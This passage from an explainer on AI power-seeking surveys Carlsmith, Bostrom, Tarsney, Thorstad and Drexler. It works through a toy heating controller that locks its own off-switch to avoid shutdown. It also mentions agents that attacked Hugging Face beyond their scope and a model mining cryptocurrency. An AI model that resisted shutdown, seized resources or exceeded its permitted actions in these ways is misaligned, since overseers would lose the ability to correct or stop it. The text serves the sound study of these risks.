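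Reach is not on the 2021 list but appears in a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. In the essay, Carlsmith asks when an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways nobody intended, and sorts the prerequisites into agency, motivation and incentives. The table applies them to a thermostat and to two versions of the room controller, both of which plan 100 hours ahead.

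| Prerequisite | Thermostat | Planner with only a heater | Planner with the guard command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: can search over plans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agency: its plans determine what it does | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agency: it follows its plans through | Has no plans | Yes | Yes |
| Agency: it considers plans for gaining power | No | No such plan exists | Yes |
| Motivation: it chooses actions for their outcomes | No | Yes | Yes |
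| Motivation: its horizon is long enough | No | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive: gaining power is its best option | No such option exists | No such option exists | Yes |

The two planners differ only in the guard command, which changes two of the rows. Reach therefore matters in two ways on this list, because a plan for gaining power must exist before a search can find it, and it must then be better than the alternatives.

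The second row matters for language models, which may be able to plan without their plans driving their output. If ROME mined cryptocurrency because its training text contained many examples of people doing so, it would not meet this prerequisite, even if it could plan well.

Carlsmith thinks that people often neglect the incentives, and that his own earlier work left them too vague. Almost any agent has some use for more power, but whether it tries to get it depends on all its options. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. Carlsmith gives no formula, but the simplest version of the comparison is that she steals if

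p × (V − I) + (1 − p) × F > S

Here p is her chance of success, V is the value of the money to her, I is her inhibition about the means, F is the value of failing, and S is the value of carrying on as before. Suppose V = 100, I = 20, F = 0 and S = 60. With a 50% chance of success, stealing scores 40, which is less than S, so she stays honest. With an 80% chance, it scores 64, which is more than S, so she steals.

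The company could respond by improving its security until her chance of success fell below 75%, which Carlsmith calls option control. It could also use motivation control by employing someone with stronger scruples. With I = 30, an 80% chance would be worth only 56. We rely on both kinds of control in ordinary life, since we make crimes difficult and teach children that crime is wrong.

Giving a thermostat only two commands is an extreme form of option control. Classic writing on AI risk tends to assume the opposite extreme, a superintelligence that can take over the world easily and in many different ways. Its chance of success is close to 1, so it can ignore the consequences of failure, and with so many routes it can probably find one it has no inhibitions about. The comparison then reduces to whether V is greater than S. On Carlsmith's account, this is why the classic argument needs only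 a weak form of instrumental convergence. A goal seems almost enough for power-seeking in these scenarios because they assume nearly unlimited reach.

### What the goal contributes

A controller that has planning and reach may still have no reason to seek power. The energy-saving controller had the same commands, model and horizon as the controller that guarded its switch, but guarding its own switch would have lowered its score.

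A goal may also concern the system's own conduct instead of an outcome. Suppose a controller loses a point whenever it finds the room cold and fails to turn on the heater. It never guards its switch, because guarding would leave the heater off for an hour and lose a point, while it breaks no rule and loses nothing when it is off. If it instead lost a point for every cold hour, including those after somebody had switched it off, it would make the same choices as the original controller and guard the switch at once.

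The horizon is part of the motivation too, but how long it has to be depends on what the system can do. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. In the room, guarding took an hour and was worthwhile only with a horizon of at least 11 hours. If the lock took one minute instead, and the controller could heat for the rest of the hour, a horizon of two hours would be enough. A designer who relies on a short horizon therefore has to check it again whenever the system gets faster.

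Carlsmith had already raised two further difficulties with short horizons. People will want to automate their long-term projects, and training on tasks with many successive steps tends to produce agents that care about later steps.

A harmful goal does not always lead to power-seeking. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies town A while cutting off town B. This harms people, but the AI seeks power only if it does something like hack into more computers to improve its calculations or resist engineers who try to remove it. An AI could plan with a broad model of the world and never consider such steps, if training had taught it not to. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking steps that are useful according to its own model.

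Human behaviour supports the emphasis on incentives. Most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, and critics of the power-seeking argument cite this as evidence against it. Carlsmith replies that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. They want the money in both cases, but trying to build the company takes far more effort and usually fails.

### Whether a goal can be fully satisfied

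A thermostat's goal seems harmless partly because it can be met. Bostrom's agent with 32 paperclips never reached that point, because it could always check its count again. He made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. The AI can always slightly raise its probability of success by making more, and if it cares about nothing else, any increase is worthwhile.

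For example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI has miscounted and fallen short, and that each check finds and repairs nine in ten of the remaining failures. The first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009, so the gains shrink quickly but never reach zero.

A thermostat does not keep checking whether the room is really at 20 degrees, because it assigns no probability to a faulty thermometer reading and so has no doubt to reduce. The setpoint itself does not prevent this behavior, since a planner with the same setpoint could keep checking the thermometer indefinitely.

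One reply to Bostrom is that each check also subtracts from the AI's utility. If success is worth 1 and each check subtracts 0.0005, the AI makes two checks and stops, because the third would add only 0.00009. Discounting has a similar effect. Suppose the AI receives its reward when it reports that it has finished, and each hour of delay reduces the reward by 1%. An hour-long check that raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the expected reward from 0.99 to 0.989, so the AI reports straight away.

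These replies work only if the drawbacks matter to the AI's own goal. Harm to other people does not deter an agent that is indifferent to it.

A designer could instead limit the AI's effort by having it accept any plan that is good enough. Suppose the room controller accepts any plan with at least 40 good hours out of 100. Heating every hour gives 42.5, so the controller can leave its switch alone. But guarding the switch gives 97.0, which also passes, and the rule doesn't favour the milder plan. Bostrom himself made this objection. If the designer raised the standard to 90 hours, only plans that guard the switch would pass.

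An AI with a bounded goal that it will almost certainly achieve has good reason to avoid risky attempts to gain power, but little reason to avoid safe ones. Suppose it has a 0.99 probability of achieving its goal by ordinary means, more power would raise this to 0.999, and a failed attempt to gain power would reduce it to zero. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 99.1%.

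### Power when the goal is unknown

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines what an agent would do if nobody knew its goal. He represents its choices as a finite decision tree that ends in various outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and on his account an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no set of utilities in advance, and has zero probability of making the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

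If one option offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may accept some loss or risk to get it. Money or computing power could have this effect if it helped with every possible aim.

Survival roughly fits the weaker condition. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and it could perhaps have obtained the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

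Most real choices are harder to rank because each option rules out something the other allows. If the room controller guards in the first hour, it can't have a warm room in that hour. If it heats, it faces the 2% risk again in the second hour. The ranking would apply if the lock worked instantly, the controller could still switch itself off, and the outcomes included the state of the room and the switch but not the lock. A guarded controller could then reproduce the old risk by switching itself off at random, so guarding would add lotteries without removing any.

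Letting outcomes swap labels, as Turner and colleagues do in their theorem, makes more options comparable. But Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power can predict what random agents tend to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence, which are easiest to see with four outcomes. With the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. With the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the others have 1/6 each. The table gives the expected utility of each for two agents:

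| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while the other prefers to favour the one good outcome. Which choice is more common among random agents depends on how many of them are easy to please, and we can't tell that if we don't know their goals. The example is also relevant to Bostrom's argument, because an agent that is content with nearly everything still wants power, but mainly to protect itself from the worst case.

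The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser would rank anything above it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful individuals have many rivals and seeking power is risky.

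His results cannot show whether planning is a precondition for seeking power, because they assume an agent that plans. The random agent picks options according to the lotteries they lead to, and a thermostat does not.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that these arguments establish enough to support fears of catastrophe. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* separates three claims that people often conflate. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would help achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

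The thermostat illustrates the gap between the first two claims because a secure electricity supply would help it, but it can't discover this means and so doesn't pursue it. Thorstad describes a different gap. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Adding planning to a system lets it discover useful means, but does not remove any values that lead it to reject them.

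He argues that the theorems mostly concern keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of subjugating humanity. They also assume almost nothing about designers, though designers will not choose goals at random. And the agents in them are oddly unbalanced, since they are clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to represent moral reasons against doing so.

A June 2026 paper repeats some of these objections, so the two papers are not independent criticisms. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also challenges the informal argument that AI systems will seek power because their goals will differ from ours. He accepts that some difference is likely. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that would hardly lead it to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little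 weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that it outweighs everything.

Thorstad doubts that ordinary training errors are likely to go so far. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but attacked anyway. Their conduct was still very far from Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

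Thorstad's main objection to the theorem of Turner and colleagues is a thought experiment called Dreamland. The theorem counts shutdown as a single state, so most reward functions favour something else. Thorstad replaces that state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent might count sheep but from which it can never leave. By the same count, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If the theorem's defenders accept this, they must also accept that there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat the sheep-counting states as equivalent, they can no longer infer much from the number of states.

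The frozen display in the room raised a similar problem. If the controller could choose any of four messages for the display to freeze on, it could end up off in four ways and guarded in two. A guarded outcome would then be best in only a third of the arrangements of rewards. As before, this would not affect a controller whose goal is a warm room. Dreamland is therefore a good objection to counting possible goals to predict what a controller with an unknown goal would do, but it does not undermine the calculation for a known goal.

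Thorstad also questions whether the counted goals were ever likely. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have acquired it. Listing more crimes he might have committed would add many more bad arrangements without making him any more likely to have one. Neither his argument nor the theorem shows whether AI training is as reliable as his upbringing, which is an empirical question.

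Thorstad cites a result by another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, that supports the same conclusion. Making few assumptions about agents' goals, Gallow finds that they tend to preserve their options and present goals and to leave less to chance, but he finds no general tendency to seek power. Predicting more requires knowing something about what the agent wants.

### Reasoning from controllers to AI

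Hundreds of millions of thermostats could have run for decades without seeking power, and this would still be poor evidence about what prevents it. Suppose they are harmless either because their reach is limited or because they can't plan. Both hypotheses predict with certainty that the next thermostat will leave its switch alone, so observing a million more would not change the odds between them.

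Simple controllers lack reach, planning and a long horizon all at once, so it is hard to tell which absence explains why they do not seek power. Statisticians call this problem confounding. The three absences go together because an engineer gains little by adding an elaborate planner to a device that can only turn a heater on and off at a constant electricity price, or by connecting a lock motor to a device that would never use it.

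Developers give language-model agents computer access, broad knowledge and long tasks together. An agent therefore differs from a thermostat in all three ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of any one.

The hypotheses lead to different advice. If limited reach keeps controllers harmless, even a brilliant planner should be harmless in a sufficiently closed environment. If the lack of planning keeps them harmless, people could give a reflex-driven device wide access without risking power-seeking, though the device could still kill people, as MCAS did.

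In the room problem, the calculation showed that removing any one of the guard command, the planning, the long horizon or the goal of a warm room stopped the controller from guarding its switch. If real systems work in the same way, a thermostat has several protections at once, so its record doesn't show how safe a system with only one of them would be. But the calculation depends on assumptions chosen to keep the problem simple.

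Trained systems provide some evidence, though they rarely separate the factors. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and then to lock away the ramps before the seekers could use them to climb in. They took control of these resources without being directly rewarded for it. Their ability to move and lock objects was clearly necessary, but Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much they planned. Like A2C with its button, they may have needed only trial and error.

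### Restricted services and the demand for agents

Controllers still give optimists some support, because they show that a system can pursue a goal usefully with very few actions. Eric Drexler developed a related idea for advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He envisaged a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent with open-ended aims. Each service would perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component, with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people wanted from a superintelligence, including developing new services.

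Reyes Premer and colleagues' water heater resembles such a service. It could plan but had very little reach, so it is better evidence for the optimist's view than a thermostat is.

Carlsmith agrees that people could probably get a lot of useful work from AI systems that lack some of the prerequisites. Looking for security holes in a program, for example, doesn't require caring about the distant future. He also sees no strong commercial case for AI systems with unlimited time horizons.

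But dividing the work doesn't always remove the agent. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a company automates the job of its chief executive with several systems. One generates plans, another predicts the earnings from each plan, a third predicts whether a panel of people would consider it legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of these systems aims to maximise the company's earnings, but the combination does. A designer would therefore have to restrict the reach of the whole arrangement as well as each part.

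Requiring human approval at certain steps would be one such restriction. Carlsmith expects competition to weaken it as people become the slowest part of the process. Drexler, however, argues that human oversight need not slow such systems down.

The broader reply to Drexler is that customers will want agents, because planning is especially useful in unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error, as in much of business, politics and science. Carlsmith adds that training a general planner and then adapting it may be cheaper than building a separate system for each task, and that a system trained on much of the internet will learn how the world works whether or not its designers want it to. He gives usefulness the most weight, but also warns that people have often wrongly predicted which abilities a task requires. Driving, for example, might have seemed to require a broad understanding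 of the world, but self-driving cars work with much less.

Restricting an AI's actions also limits what it can be used for. An AI that nobody needed to use could stay locked in a box, as Carlsmith observes, but any useful work requires some ability to affect the world. An AI that runs a company can't avoid every kind of power-seeking, since acquiring money and customers is part of the job.

Widening an ideal planner's reach also never lowers the best score it can achieve, because the planner can ignore any added command that doesn't help. A buyer who compared heating controllers only by their hours of warmth would choose the one that locks its own switch so that no one can turn it off.
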